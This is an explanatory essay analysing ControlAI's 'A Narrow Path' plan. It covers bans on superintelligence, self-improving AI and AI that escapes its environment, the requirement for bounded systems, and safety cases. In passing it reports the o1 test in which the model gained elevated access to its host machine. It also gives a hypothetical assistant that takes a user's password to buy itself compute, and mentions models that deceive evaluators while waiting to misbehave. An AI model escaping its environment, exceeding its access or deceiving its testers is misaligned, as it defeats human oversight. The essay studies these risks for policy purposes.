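# A Narrow Path: ControlAI's plan to license AI systems and require that they be bounded

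## What is A Narrow Path and what does it assume?

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence for at least 20 years, meaning AI that surpasses humans across a general range of tasks. ControlAI, a campaign group with offices in London and Washington, published it in October 2024. Andrea Miotti, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge (2024) announced it on 7 October on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers post their work. David Wood (2024), who chaired a webinar on the plan that November, names Miotti as the plan's lead author in *The Narrow Path – questions and answers*.

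ControlAI was founded in 2023, according to Built In's company profile, *ControlAI*. ControlAI's *About Us* describes the group as a non-profit that drafts bills, runs campaigns and tries to influence policymakers. Miotti is its founder and chief executive, and Bilge works there as a policy researcher. The plan is therefore advocacy, written for lawmakers. ControlAI later built a lobbying programme, the Direct Institutional Plan, on the plan's principles, according to *Designing the DIP*. ControlAI's 2025 briefs restate some of the plan's rules, with differences.

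*A Narrow Path* asks how to respond if AI poses a risk of human extinction. The response would have to solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave behind a stable world in which countries had coordinated, with no single power imposing its will on the rest. ControlAI says it wrote the plan because it could find no other that tried to answer the whole question. Working backwards from a required result leads to much stricter proposals than asking what a parliament might pass this year.

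In a second essay that month, Wood sorted the available strategies by who may work towards superintelligence: everyone, if they are careful; a single global body; or nobody, until it is clear how to make superintelligence safe. Under a fourth strategy, the world halts all improvements to AI platforms. Wood puts *A Narrow Path* under "nobody", since it restricts specific steps towards superintelligence and leaves the rest of AI development alone.

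### The three phases

Phase 0, Safety, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. A Narrow Path says countries should immediately adopt a set of institutions, laws and policies, including bans on certain kinds of AI, a requirement that developers justify in advance what a system will not do, and licences. In a Future of Life Institute interview of 25 October 2024, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti explained that the first thing to do is to stop losing. Other AI would continue, and Miotti expects it to automate the vast majority of labour during those 20 years, even without superintelligence.

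Phase 1, Stability, addresses the most likely way for Phase 0 to fail. A country that limits its own developers while its rivals race ahead will come under pressure to drop the limits, and a rogue group may ignore them from the start. A Narrow Path therefore proposes an international oversight system that can withstand both, modeled largely on the institutions that govern nuclear technology.

Phase 2, Flourishing, covers what to build once the first two phases are in place. Its goal is transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to automate much human labour and research while people keep control of them. A Narrow Path proposes developing a science of intelligence and an accompanying metrology, or science of measurement, so that engineers can work out what a system will be able to do before they build it. Wood argues that this science needs urgent priority because understanding of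 how new abilities emerge is still rudimentary, although its placement in Phase 2 suggests that it can wait. Wood seems right, since a developer who must justify in advance what a system will not do already needs some of the knowledge that Phase 2 is supposed to supply.

### Training, computing power, licences and safety cases

A system such as ChatGPT is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Programmers write the recipe, but the parameters start out random and training sets their values. During training, a computer gives the network an example, such as a passage of text without its next word, and compares the network's prediction with the right answer. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the parameter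 a little in that direction. After trillions of words, the network predicts text well and has also picked up abilities that nobody specified, such as writing software. Miotti describes such systems as grown, whereas ordinary software is designed. Developers can look up every parameter and still not know what the network can do.

All this takes arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of it, such as a single addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

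C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total number of operations in the training run, N the number of parameters and D the number of word-pieces in the training text. A network with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion word-pieces needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed. A chip that manages 10^15 FLOP/s would take some 190 years over that run, and 10,000 such chips, if they never idled, about a week.

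Training compute is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before a run begins and the machines are large, expensive and fairly easy to find. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that computing power is the best available proxy for how capable a system will be, but warned against relying on it alone. Better methods can produce more capable systems with the same number of operations. Miotti's example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance the size of a network against the amount of training data. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1, also become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a count of training FLOP leaves out.

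A licence is permission that a regulator grants in advance, on conditions, and can withdraw. Unlike a ban, it keeps the activity lawful for those who meet the conditions. The developer must show the regulator that it meets them before acting, whereas under liability law a victim must usually prove fault after the harm. A Narrow Path proposes separate licences for training, computing facilities and applications.

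A developer can show what is required with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. For a bridge, one of Miotti's own comparisons, the top claim is that it will carry a certain number of cars. Narrower claims about the strength of the steel, the heaviest expected load and the margin between the two support the top claim, and each is supported by tests or calculations that an inspector can check and dispute. *A Narrow Path* calls the equivalent document a safety justification, and the document's top claim is about which dangerous abilities a system will not use.

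### Why 20 years

Miotti calls the 20-year figure a "forcing function". Policy proposals often aim only to help somewhat, which makes it hard to show that they have failed. With a specific target, the authors had to imagine all their measures in force and ask whether they would then expect superintelligence to stay unbuilt for 20 years. Miotti likens this to working through a mathematical proof. A cap on training FLOP, for instance, might work for five years and then fail as better algorithms reach the same abilities with less computation. A cap alone therefore does not meet the 20-year target, which is one reason for the plan's other conditions.

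The comparison with a proof is slightly too generous, because the final step is a forecast by the people who designed the measures. Even if every country had adopted them in 2024, nobody could confirm the forecast before 2044. But the 20-year figure gives critics a specific claim to dispute. If they can name a route to superintelligence that the rules leave open during that period, ControlAI has to close it or give up the claim.

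Miotti justifies choosing 20 years, rather than 5 or 50, by how slowly governments work. Miotti argues that new institutions, international agreements and the foundations of a science all take a long time to build, and that people habitually underestimate how long. Miotti says some people who know this kind of work think 20 years may be too short. The figure is a judgement about institutions, and Miotti offered no schedule of how many years each part would take.

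The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, was sceptical of any moratorium of fixed length. Its *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024) preferred a halt until humanity is ready to proceed, though MIRI was glad to see a duration in decades. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because *A Narrow Path* frames its question in terms of *at least* 20 years. When the interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that the wait should in principle last until the problems are solved, with 20 years as a figure for people to rally around, Miotti agreed. But the objection still applies to any law with an expiry date, since the law could expire before anyone has learned to control such systems.

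A shorter delay has prominent defenders too. In July 2026 the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that ends badly, published a plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, as wanting development spread over "maybe a decade or so". Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe the plan as one in which a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040, when it arrives. The final phase of Miotti and colleagues' plan stops at transformative AI under human control and does not include superintelligence.

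### The premises

The plan is urgent only if superintelligence is fairly near. A Narrow Path, published in October 2024, estimates that it is 3 to 15 years away, so between late 2027 and 2039. On that estimate, the plan's measures would have to hold for 5 to 17 years after superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Miotti takes the lower figure from a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the upper one from a scenario in which larger training runs stop bringing improvements and progress has to come from better algorithms.

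The lower figure seems hard to support. Altman's phrase, which Thomas Wheeler (2024) quoted that same month, was "a few thousand days", and two or three thousand days is about five and a half to just over eight years. Miotti does not rely on the exact range. He argues that even 15 years is short by the standards of governments, and that the problem of control needs solving first whatever the date. That argument works within the range, but it would fail if the date were, say, 60 years away, because a 20-year prohibition starting now would then have drawbacks and prevent nothing.

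This premise also fared worst in an early check of the plan's sources. On LessWrong, a discussion forum where *A Narrow Path* was also announced, a commenter checked four factual claims in the introduction and judged two of them poorly supported. One was that recent history shows people can create AI that rivals humanity. Its footnote led to a *Scientific American* article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test in March 2023, on which it scored 155. The commenter thought the claim was probably true but that the article didn't support it. The other was an estimate of what building such AI would cost, which *A Narrow Path* called reasonable without giving a source.

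A third claim, that AI companies publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if", was accepted at first. The footnotes cited an essay by Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the chief executive of Anthropic, and an OpenAI announcement of research grants. A later commenter replied that Balwit had written in a purely personal capacity and that both texts use hedged phrases such as "could arrive". The commenter is right about the quoted wording.

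So all three claims about how feasible superintelligence is, and how firmly companies expect it, had weak or overstated sourcing. This is more a fault in the introduction's footnotes than a reason to think the premise is false. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal with a similar aim, cites better evidence from measurements of AI systems completing longer and longer tasks, notably in software engineering. It also concedes that the date of superintelligence is hard to predict.

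The plan also depends on the claim that nobody can now control a superintelligence or predict what one could do. The LessWrong check did not cover this premise, which matters more to the argument than the timing does. Miotti criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback as a method of control. In this method, people rate a model's answers and further training shifts the parameters towards the answers they prefer. Miotti compares it to using candy and a stick to train an animal one does not understand. The behaviour improves, but the trainer learns little about what the animal will do elsewhere. The treaty proposal supports the point with documented misbehaviour by recent models, in laboratories and in public use. These cases show that present methods do not make present systems reliable. It is an inference that the same methods would fail with far more capable systems, though it would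 be odd to expect them to work better there.

Docker raised scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data that go into it, as a counterexample to the claim that developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do. Miotti granted that they help. Developers can tell that ten times the computing power will yield a stronger model, but not at what point it will program or persuade people as well as a given human professional. A regulator who must decide in advance which systems to allow needs to know about those specific abilities.

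Last, A Narrow Path assumes that a single failure could be final. Engineers learned to build safe bridges partly by studying the ones that fell down. If the first uncontrolled superintelligence kills or permanently overpowers everyone, nobody will be able to study the failure and fix it. According to the executive summary, success in building superintelligence would risk human extinction. In the interview, Miotti went further and called extinction the default outcome, while acknowledging that others are sceptical. The plan needs only the weaker claim, since people accept heavy precautions against disasters that are merely possible.

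To support this fourth claim, the introduction lists people who have acknowledged the danger, including Altman, the signatories of two open letters and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. The first commenter judged the claim mostly well supported. But the list shows that prominent people take the possibility seriously, not how likely they think it is. Sunak spoke of humanity losing control of AI "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", not as the default outcome.

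## Which kinds of AI does the plan ban outright?

*A Narrow Path* would ban superintelligence, AI systems that improve other AI systems, and AI systems that can break out of the environment where their developer runs them. ControlAI's 2025 brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, restates these bans for lawmakers. Under the brief, a regulator could enforce the bans even against models too small to need a licence, and could delete a system that broke them. The brief also prohibits any system whose developer cannot show in advance what the system will not do, but this is more a demand for evidence than a ban on a kind of AI.

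ControlAI words the bans differently from one document to the next, sometimes in ways that change what a developer may do. A third version is in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced the bill in the British Parliament.

| | *A Narrow Path* (2024) | *A New Regulator* (2025) | British bill |
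|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Licences restrict the general intelligence of AI systems | Systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks | No system that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities |
| AI improving AI | No AIs that improve other AIs "at machine speed" | Systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that people did not write directly | No AI systems doing a substantial share of AI research with "material autonomy" |
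| Breaking out | No AIs "capable of breaking out of their environment" | Systems must not be able to escape their environment | No separate ban, but developers must take precautions against improving a system's hacking ability |

### Superintelligence

A Narrow Path would ban superintelligence on the premise that nobody could control it and that one failure could be final. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, would clearly remain legal because it does nothing else, even though it far outperforms people at that task. A single system that outperformed people at programming, persuasion, scientific research and military planning would clearly be illegal.

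The wording gives little guidance on systems that fall between these cases. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti described superintelligence both as AI smarter than any human and as AI smarter than most humans combined. A system slightly better than the best specialist in every field would fit the first description but perhaps not the second.

The 2024 plan prohibits superintelligence indirectly, through licences and restrictions on general intelligence, including a test that compares a system with a remote worker. The Phase 0 headings that Wood lists from the plan do not include a separate prohibition. ControlAI added one in its 2025 brief, and then stopped comparing AI with people. Its British bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage the country's security by neutralising or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or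 the police. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate proposal with a similar test of whether AI could compromise national security on its own and escape human oversight.

The older and newer definitions can cover different systems. Under the bill, a specialised hacking system that could disable police communications across Britain might count as superintelligence even if it could do nothing else, while a system that beat people at every intellectual task might not count if it had no way of resisting the state.

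Lawmakers may find a definition based on danger easier to accept. But an inspector couldn't use either definition to identify which training run will produce the forbidden system, because developers usually learn what a model can do only after training it. The bill partly deals with this by also punishing developers who recklessly risk creating a superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* relies on its other rules to stop developers well before that point.

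### Why two of the bans protect every other limit

A regulator who approves an AI system needs it to stay as it was when inspectors examined it, and to stay on machines that they can reach. If AI systems can improve AI systems, a model that passed its tests in March may have a much stronger successor by June, and regulators will learn little about that successor from the March results. If a system can break out of its environment, it can run on machines that nobody monitors, and shutting down the original data centre will not stop it. Each failure also makes the other more likely, because an escaped system could improve itself unobserved, and an improved system could get past barriers that its developers built for a weaker one.

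Miotti therefore treats both bans as conditions for any working safety regime. Miotti compares an AI that can break out to a prisoner who can open the cell door, which makes the jail useless. The clearest example for self-improvement is a cap on training FLOP, which would fail much sooner if AI systems were finding better algorithms.

Speed is the other concern. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build the next, and each new generation works twice as fast as its predecessor. The waits between generations are then

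12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months,

and the sum never exceeds 24. A regulator who needs six months to examine a model would fall behind from the third generation on. This is a toy calculation. Chips take time to make and experiments take time to run, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the waits may stop shrinking. But the ban can be worthwhile without an endless series, since two or three fast generations could be enough to overtake the inspectors.

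Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is less likely than most people in the debate assume. People have reason to fear AI more capable than themselves, and Salib points out that an AI system would have similar reasons to fear a more capable successor, even one that came from improving itself. Salib concludes that regulators should concentrate harder on other risks rather than relax.

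The argument seems to affect *A Narrow Path* only slightly. In the case that worries Miotti most, people at an AI company want a better model and use their current one to build it. The current model's preferences would matter mainly if the company also let it decide whether to build the new one.

### What counts as a found system

"AI that improves AI" could cover almost any software in a laboratory, even a spell-checker. To narrow the phrase, Miotti and colleagues coined the term "found system" for software that comes from mathematical optimisation rather than being written line by line.

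A spam filter is a found system if a programmer makes it by training a network on a million messages that people have already sorted. Nobody wrote the rule that the network follows, and it may be impossible to state that rule in words. A filter is not a found system if the programmer writes its rules by hand, such as a rule that blocks any message from an unknown sender that mentions a lottery. If that filter makes a mistake, the programmer can find the rule responsible and change it. The definition doesn't depend on size or power, so it covers both ChatGPT and a small network that reads handwritten postcodes.

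A Narrow Path draws the line here because developers understand found systems, such as neural networks, least and find them hardest to limit. The ban applies when one found system improves another. People may still improve a neural network themselves, and hand-written code may optimise other hand-written code. Ordinary training also remains lawful, because a hand-written program adjusts the network. A language model could also write payroll software, because the result is not a found system.

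Miotti gave a clear example of what A Narrow Path is meant to prevent: GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5. Using AI to record and transcribe a meeting is allowed, even if the participants are planning a new model. When Docker asked about Nvidia using AI to design chips, Miotti said the policy does not cover it.

The chip exception is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the ban. Better chips provide more computing power for the next model, which might improve it more than minor changes to code would. The British bill counts the design and manufacture of specialised AI hardware as AI research, so ControlAI seems to have reconsidered the exception.

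Even in the GPT-4 example, GPT-4 would normally write a training program, which is ordinary code, for engineers to run, rather than adjust GPT-5's parameters itself. The ban would cover this only if "improve" includes indirect help, and then someone has to decide how much help is too much. Miotti accepted that such help is a matter of degree. In his view, companies should have protocols against handing the whole process over to AI and should teach their employees that doing so is dangerous, and courts would settle the borderline cases.

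Read literally, the ban would cover reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most familiar method of making chatbots behave better. People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers usually train another network to predict the ratings, and that network then scores the answers. This means one found system is improving another at machine speed. ControlAI can hardly have intended to ban this, but its definition does not exclude it. An exemption for feedback would need careful drafting, because a model that grades its successor's work can also make the successor more capable.

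### The dispute over the definition

One commenter on *A Narrow Path* argued that the self-improvement ban did not belong in a safety plan. The commenter thought that it dealt with few threats the other conditions missed, and that governments would either find it too unpopular to adopt or weaken it until it was useless. The commenter preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other conditions and relied more on reacting to problems as they appeared.

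The authors replied that the definition of found systems makes the rule much less burdensome, because it limits the rule to a very small subset of AI activity and leaves most harmless software alone. A commenter then asked whether the definition would include nearly every useful AI system, since training sets the parameters of ChatGPT and its competitors. If so, the commenter said, the rule was still fairly onerous.

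That comment is right about the definition. Nearly all the AI that people pay for today is a found system, and the term does little to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. But A Narrow Path is right that the ban is much narrower than the definition. A lawyer who drafts contracts with ChatGPT is using a found system and breaks no rule. The ban would mostly affect one use of AI within companies that build models, though those companies value that use very highly.

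The complaint that the ban must be either too disruptive or too weak is harder to answer. If "considerably" means that a model may not write any training code, every AI laboratory has to reorganise its work. If it means only that a model may not run the whole process alone, a company can hand nearly everything over to the model and keep one engineer in charge. A Narrow Path does not offer a measure for setting a limit between these two readings.

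The claim that the ban adds little protection is less convincing. Another commenter thought the plan's main weakness was its reliance on monitoring large data centres, which cannot easily stop progress in algorithms. The self-improvement ban targets that gap more directly than any other part of the plan. It may be hard to enforce because useful experiments can be small, but without it the plan would do very little to slow the discovery of better methods.

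### What laboratories would have to stop

Miotti noted in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI already used their own models to speed up their engineers' work. But Miotti said Altman had once called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, so dangerous that OpenAI would never do it. Miotti argued that the danger grows as companies hand more of the work to machines they do not understand.

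If the ban covers all considerable help, as Miotti's GPT-4 example suggests, a laboratory could not use one model to write much of the next model's training code, choose and interpret the experiments behind it, or manage its training. Its researchers would have to do these jobs themselves, using AI only for transcription and other incidental tasks, though the laboratory could still sell models to customers who do not develop AI. How much the ban slows research depends on how much of that research AI already does. If a model only tidies code, the ban mostly prevents a practice from growing, but if models do most of the work, obeying the ban would slow research considerably. As laboratories delegate more to AI, the objection that the ban slows research too much therefore gets stronger, while the objection that it addresses few additional threats gets weaker.

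The British bill would probably require less. Under its definition, a system acts with material autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Suppose a model proposes ten experiments and an engineer approves the list. The bill would seem to allow that, though the model has done much of what Miotti wanted to prevent. If the model is better than the engineer at choosing experiments, the engineer has little reason to refuse. Elsewhere, in its test for whether a system can hack or manipulate people independently, the bill excludes human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The definition of material autonomy has no such phrase, and ControlAI should probably add it.

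The bill may be too strict in another respect. Its list of AI research includes testing and validating AI systems and devising ways to evaluate them. A laboratory that let a model search freely for dangerous behaviour in another model could therefore commit an offence, unless a person approved each stage. Developers would lose some help they might want in checking that their systems are safe.

### Breaking out of the environment

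Miotti's main example of a breakout comes from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, reported in September 2024. The testers gave o1 a computer security puzzle that a fault in the setup had made impossible to solve. By Miotti's account, o1 gained high-level access to the virtual machine hosting the puzzle, started a fresh environment and solved the puzzle there. It got past one boundary but stayed on the server. Miotti acknowledged that people dispute whether this was a real breakout, and wanted independent inspectors, not the company, to decide such cases.

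For example, an assistant stays within its limits when it reads its user's calendar with permission, but not when it finds the user's password and buys itself computing power. Docker suggested that companies would want to prevent such behaviour anyway, because it harms their customers and could get the companies into legal trouble. Miotti replied that competition pushes companies to grant too much access, because a system with more access can do more useful work.

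Accidents and rogue actors would remain even if every company meant well. Miotti thinks making developers liable for harm would strengthen their incentives, but wants the condition itself to be compulsory.

The simplest way for a developer to comply would be to restrict what a model can reach without changing its skills. Whether that would satisfy a ban on systems "capable" of breaking out depends on which environments the ban covers. Any model that is good at finding security flaws could escape from a sufficiently poorly secured environment. If the model must be unable to escape from any possible environment, the ban would outlaw most strong programming models, including those that help defenders repair software. If the ban covers only the environment in which the developer runs the model, the developer can comply by strengthening the barriers and reducing the model's permissions.

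Miotti seems to intend something close to the narrower meaning. In the interview, Miotti said that companies should build environments that make escape impossible and bear the burden of proving it. If they discover that a model can escape, they should remove the ability or constrain it, and if they can do neither, the model should not exist. Under ControlAI's 2025 brief, the regulator could also forbid connections to outside systems that it considers unsafe, even if the developer has authorised them. But ControlAI's UK version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* requires only that systems "must not escape". A developer with a badly secured model would comply with that wording until the model escaped, so the "able to" wording is better.

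Restricting access also has limits. Answering a question from the webinar audience, Wood cited the long history of leaks from supposedly secure biological laboratories and warned that some AI systems might escape by manipulating people. Wood thought it better to forbid certain experiments until their safety is clear. A developer can restrict only the copies of a model that it controls. If it publishes the model's parameters, or a thief takes them, whoever has the copy decides what the model can reach. Under the narrower meaning of "capable", a developer would therefore have to keep the parameters secret and secure for as long as the model could do harm outside its barriers.

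## What does it mean for an AI system to be bounded?

*A Narrow Path* also includes the condition "no unbounded AIs". Before deploying a system, a developer would have to be able to state what it will and will not be able to do under given conditions of use. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti compared this to the calculations that engineers make before they build a plane or a nuclear power plant. AI developers, by contrast, may still be discovering a model's abilities a year after testing it.

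The 2025 brief makes this a documentation requirement by stating that AI systems without safety cases "should not be developed or deployed". ControlAI describes safety cases as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". The brief is stricter than Miotti in covering development as well as deployment, but it requires less of the system itself, which may still have a capability that it won't use.

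A bounded system is one whose developer can justify, before running it, that it will not use any capability of concern. Any other system is unbounded. "Unbounded" here describes what people know about the system, not limitless power. A chatbot that could never help anyone make a weapon is still unbounded if nobody can show this. If a researcher found a way to show it, the chatbot could become bounded without any change to its parameters.

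### The parts of the rule

Miotti counts an ability as a capability of concern if a jurisdiction considers it dangerous or makes it illegal. Miotti's examples are helping to develop biological weapons and assisting with classified information about nuclear weapons. Under the 2025 brief, an AI Safety Board would define the capabilities that matter for licensing.

The definition is too broad. Libel is illegal in many countries, and any system that writes fluent prose can write a libel, so no chatbot could pass. The board would need a short list of grave dangers, and it would have to decide how much of each dangerous ability to allow. Explaining how viruses enter cells gives a would-be attacker a little help, as a school textbook does, but correcting mistakes in a laboratory procedure gives much more. The list would also protect only against dangers the board has thought of, which is a weakness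 because the rule is based on the premise that models keep surprising their developers.

The developer needs a separate argument for each item on the list. Evidence that a model cannot break into computers does not show whether it can help someone grow a pathogen.

Timing determines what evidence the developer can use. Before training, the developer knows the training data, the design of the network, the kinds of output it can produce and how smaller versions behaved, but cannot test the model itself. After training, people can test the model, but only by running it. If the rule required a complete argument before the first run, that argument could not include any test results from the model.

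The rule makes more sense if read as working in stages. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers in some fields write a safety case before they build a system and keep updating it throughout the system's life. ControlAI seems to intend something similar, since it calls in its brief for licensing to ensure that models are safe before, during and after development.

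The developer also has the burden of proof. If nobody knows whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the developer cannot run it. The developer could run it if the law instead required the regulator to prove the model was dangerous. Buhl and colleagues, like ControlAI, presume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

In the 2025 brief, this presumption covers even models too small to need a licence, because the bans apply to them too. A student who trains a network to read handwritten postcodes would need a safety case, though one paragraph would be enough. A regulator should probably exempt whole classes of such systems rather than review millions of safety cases.

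### Three worked examples

Miotti's easiest example is a convolutional neural network (a type suited to images) that looks for cancer in medical scans. Its developer can argue that it was trained only on pictures of cancer, can output only text and has no access to anything that runs code. Miotti would be "pretty confident" that such a network could not hack other systems, and also expects it could not improve itself.

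The limit on outputs is the main safeguard here. A network that can only choose between "tumour" and "no tumour" cannot write a computer virus, whatever it has learned. An inspector can confirm this limit by reading the few lines of code that turn the network's numbers into an answer. The training data would matter more if the network could write any text, since that would include computer code.

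The argument fails if a hospital replaces the network with a general model that can also read scans, because the premises about training data and outputs are no longer true, even though the job is the same. A bounded network can also be unsafe for patients. It could miss one tumour in five and still be bounded, because a regulator would be unlikely to list misdiagnosis as a capability of concern.

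AlphaFold is much more powerful, and Miotti was slightly more careful about it. Its developer could be very confident, though perhaps not certain, that it will output only protein structures, especially if nobody connects it to other tools. This is a good argument that AlphaFold will not hack a bank, but it doesn't settle whether AlphaFold could help someone make biological weapons, because some toxins are proteins. For that, the developer would also need an argument from biology that knowing a protein's shape gives an attacker little help.

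The condition about tools could also fail without any change to AlphaFold. If a laboratory linked AlphaFold to a language model that proposes a new protein, sends the design to AlphaFold and revises it based on the predicted shape, the two together could do design work that AlphaFold cannot do alone. A safety case for AlphaFold would not cover the combined system. In the 2025 LessWrong essay *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz distinguishes a model's properties from those of the joint system that contains it, and argues that the joint system's abilities determine the effects people care about.

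Miotti's hardest example is a general model whose developer guarantees that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model has not inferred chemistry from something else, such as learning English. Miotti would accept these guarantees as enough proof that the model cannot talk about chemistry.

The argument depends on the second premise, which is much harder to support than the first. A developer can search the data for chemistry, although a filter would have to find it among trillions of words, including in cookery books, crime novels and news reports about factory fires. But no search can show what a model has inferred from the remaining data, and a model that knows physics and medicine already knows much that would help it infer chemistry.

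The model could also learn chemistry later, if a user pasted in a textbook chapter or a customer trained it further. The guarantee therefore needs limits on how people use the model as well as on its training data. Even then, the guarantee would mainly cover chemical weapons, and the model would be of little use to a pharmacist.

### Why bounded does not mean narrow

Docker suggested in the interview that "unbounded" meant "general", and that narrow systems such as AlphaFold have some safety built in. Miotti was right to disagree, because a narrow system can be unbounded. A tool that only designs proteins may be as narrow as AlphaFold, but if it can design a toxin, its developer will struggle to show that nobody can use it for that. Buhl and colleagues name biological design tools among the narrower systems for which safety cases may be useful.

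In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the related point that being a tool does not make an AI system safe. Aguirre wants developers to build controllable "Tool AI" instead of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but claims only that such tools are not inherently unsafe, like a chainsaw as opposed to a pet tiger. Aguirre also allows for systems that are strong in two of the three properties, though these carry more risk and need major efforts to manage.

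In principle, a general system could be bounded too. Its developer would only have to show that it will not do certain things, without listing everything it can do, which may be impossible. Miotti expects that better interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) or new ways of designing and training models could make this possible. Miotti makes an exception for superintelligence in the fullest sense, because its limits may be too hard to predict.

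Miotti also conceded that nobody had yet bounded a general system. If that is right, enforcing the rule that month would have outlawed ChatGPT and its competitors. Yet Miotti said that other AI development would continue and automate most labour within 20 years. Under the rule, that could happen only if developers quickly learn to bound general models, narrow systems can do most of that labour, or a fairly weak justification is enough.

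### Unable, unwilling or prevented

A developer who claims that a model will not help make a biological weapon could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it has the knowledge but refuses every request, or that it would answer but a filter blocks the answer before the user sees it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the arguments for these claims inability, trustworthiness and control, respectively.

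An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if someone runs the model on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. First, a red team, which plays the attacker, works out how the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs substitute tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. Finally, the developer trains the model to do these tasks and shows that it still fails. Without this training, the model might have the skill but fail because nobody had prompted it in the right way. The weak point is the red team, which has to be about as inventive as the users and models it stands in for.

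To make a trustworthiness argument, the developer tests the model's behaviour in many situations and argues that it will behave the same way in use. The argument can fail if millions of users put more effort into tricking the model than the testers did, or if a rare input that no tester tried sets off bad behaviour. Clymer and colleagues also consider a model that behaves well only because it is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, and they think ruling this out will probably require fundamental research advances.

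A control argument rests on worst-case assumptions about the model and its users, and on a red team's attempts to get past the restrictions. The result holds only where those restrictions are in place, so it does not cover a stolen copy. A stolen model may not keep refusing for long either, since the thief can train it to stop. Only the model's lack of a capability still limits what the thief can do with it, unless the thief can teach it that capability.

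ControlAI accepts all of these arguments in its documents without separating them. Miotti asked developers to state what a system will be "able to do", which requires that the system be unable to do other things. But Miotti would also be satisfied if a developer showed that a fully general model will not generate dangerous information, which a reliable refusal or a filter could achieve. In the cancer example, Miotti relied partly on withholding access to tools. The 2025 phrase "won't use" is broad enough to cover any of these arguments.

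This flexibility is useful because a model that helps scientists develop vaccines needs knowledge of viruses. But a regulator should at least require developers to state which claim they are making.

Clymer and colleagues expect that as models become more powerful, developers will rely first on inability, then on control, and then on trustworthiness. They suggest that people may eventually have to defer to AI advisers that have proved at least as credible as human experts. ControlAI's wording would allow even that argument, though Miotti seems very unlikely to accept it.

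### How much proof is enough

ControlAI's brief puts the burden of proof on developers, so they lose if the evidence falls short, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution and also set a standard, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The brief requires only "robust" arguments, with no probability or level of confidence. Miotti didn't give one either when discussing the examples, where the language ranges from being "pretty confident" about the cancer network to a guarantee about the chemistry data.

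Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, go further and sketch a safety case for a model with a trillion parameters that anyone can use through a free account. Its claims are that the model lacks certain abilities, and its evidence includes test results and a report by outside red teamers. The case allows for one year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and for a limited amount of extra training. Beyond that, it expires and the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues present the case only as an illustration and do not suggest that such a case would be sufficient.

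*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and Krueger, 2024) proposes that regulators name categories of risk and set a limit for each. Developers would have to show that their practices keep each risk below its limit. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, internal workings or training, and from the company's operations, including its security and emergency plans.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) requires stronger evidence of safety the more of Aguirre's three properties a system has to a high degree. A system with one, such as AlphaFold, needs a safety audit. A system with two, such as OpenAI's o3, needs a numerical estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level. A system with all three needs a formal proof that people can control it. The standards also prohibit systems above fixed limits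 on computing power until countries agree to lift those limits.

| Proposal | What the developer must show is unlikely | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | An event that kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10 million per year |
| Wasil and colleagues | Widespread loss of control, or a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons | 1 in 100,000 for each, with no period given |
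| Clymer and colleagues | A catastrophe, for instance one with thousands of deaths | 1 in 1,000 per period of deployment |
| Future of Life Institute, for systems with two properties | Major harm | An "authorized" level, with no number |
| ControlAI, 2025 | Use of a capability of concern | None |

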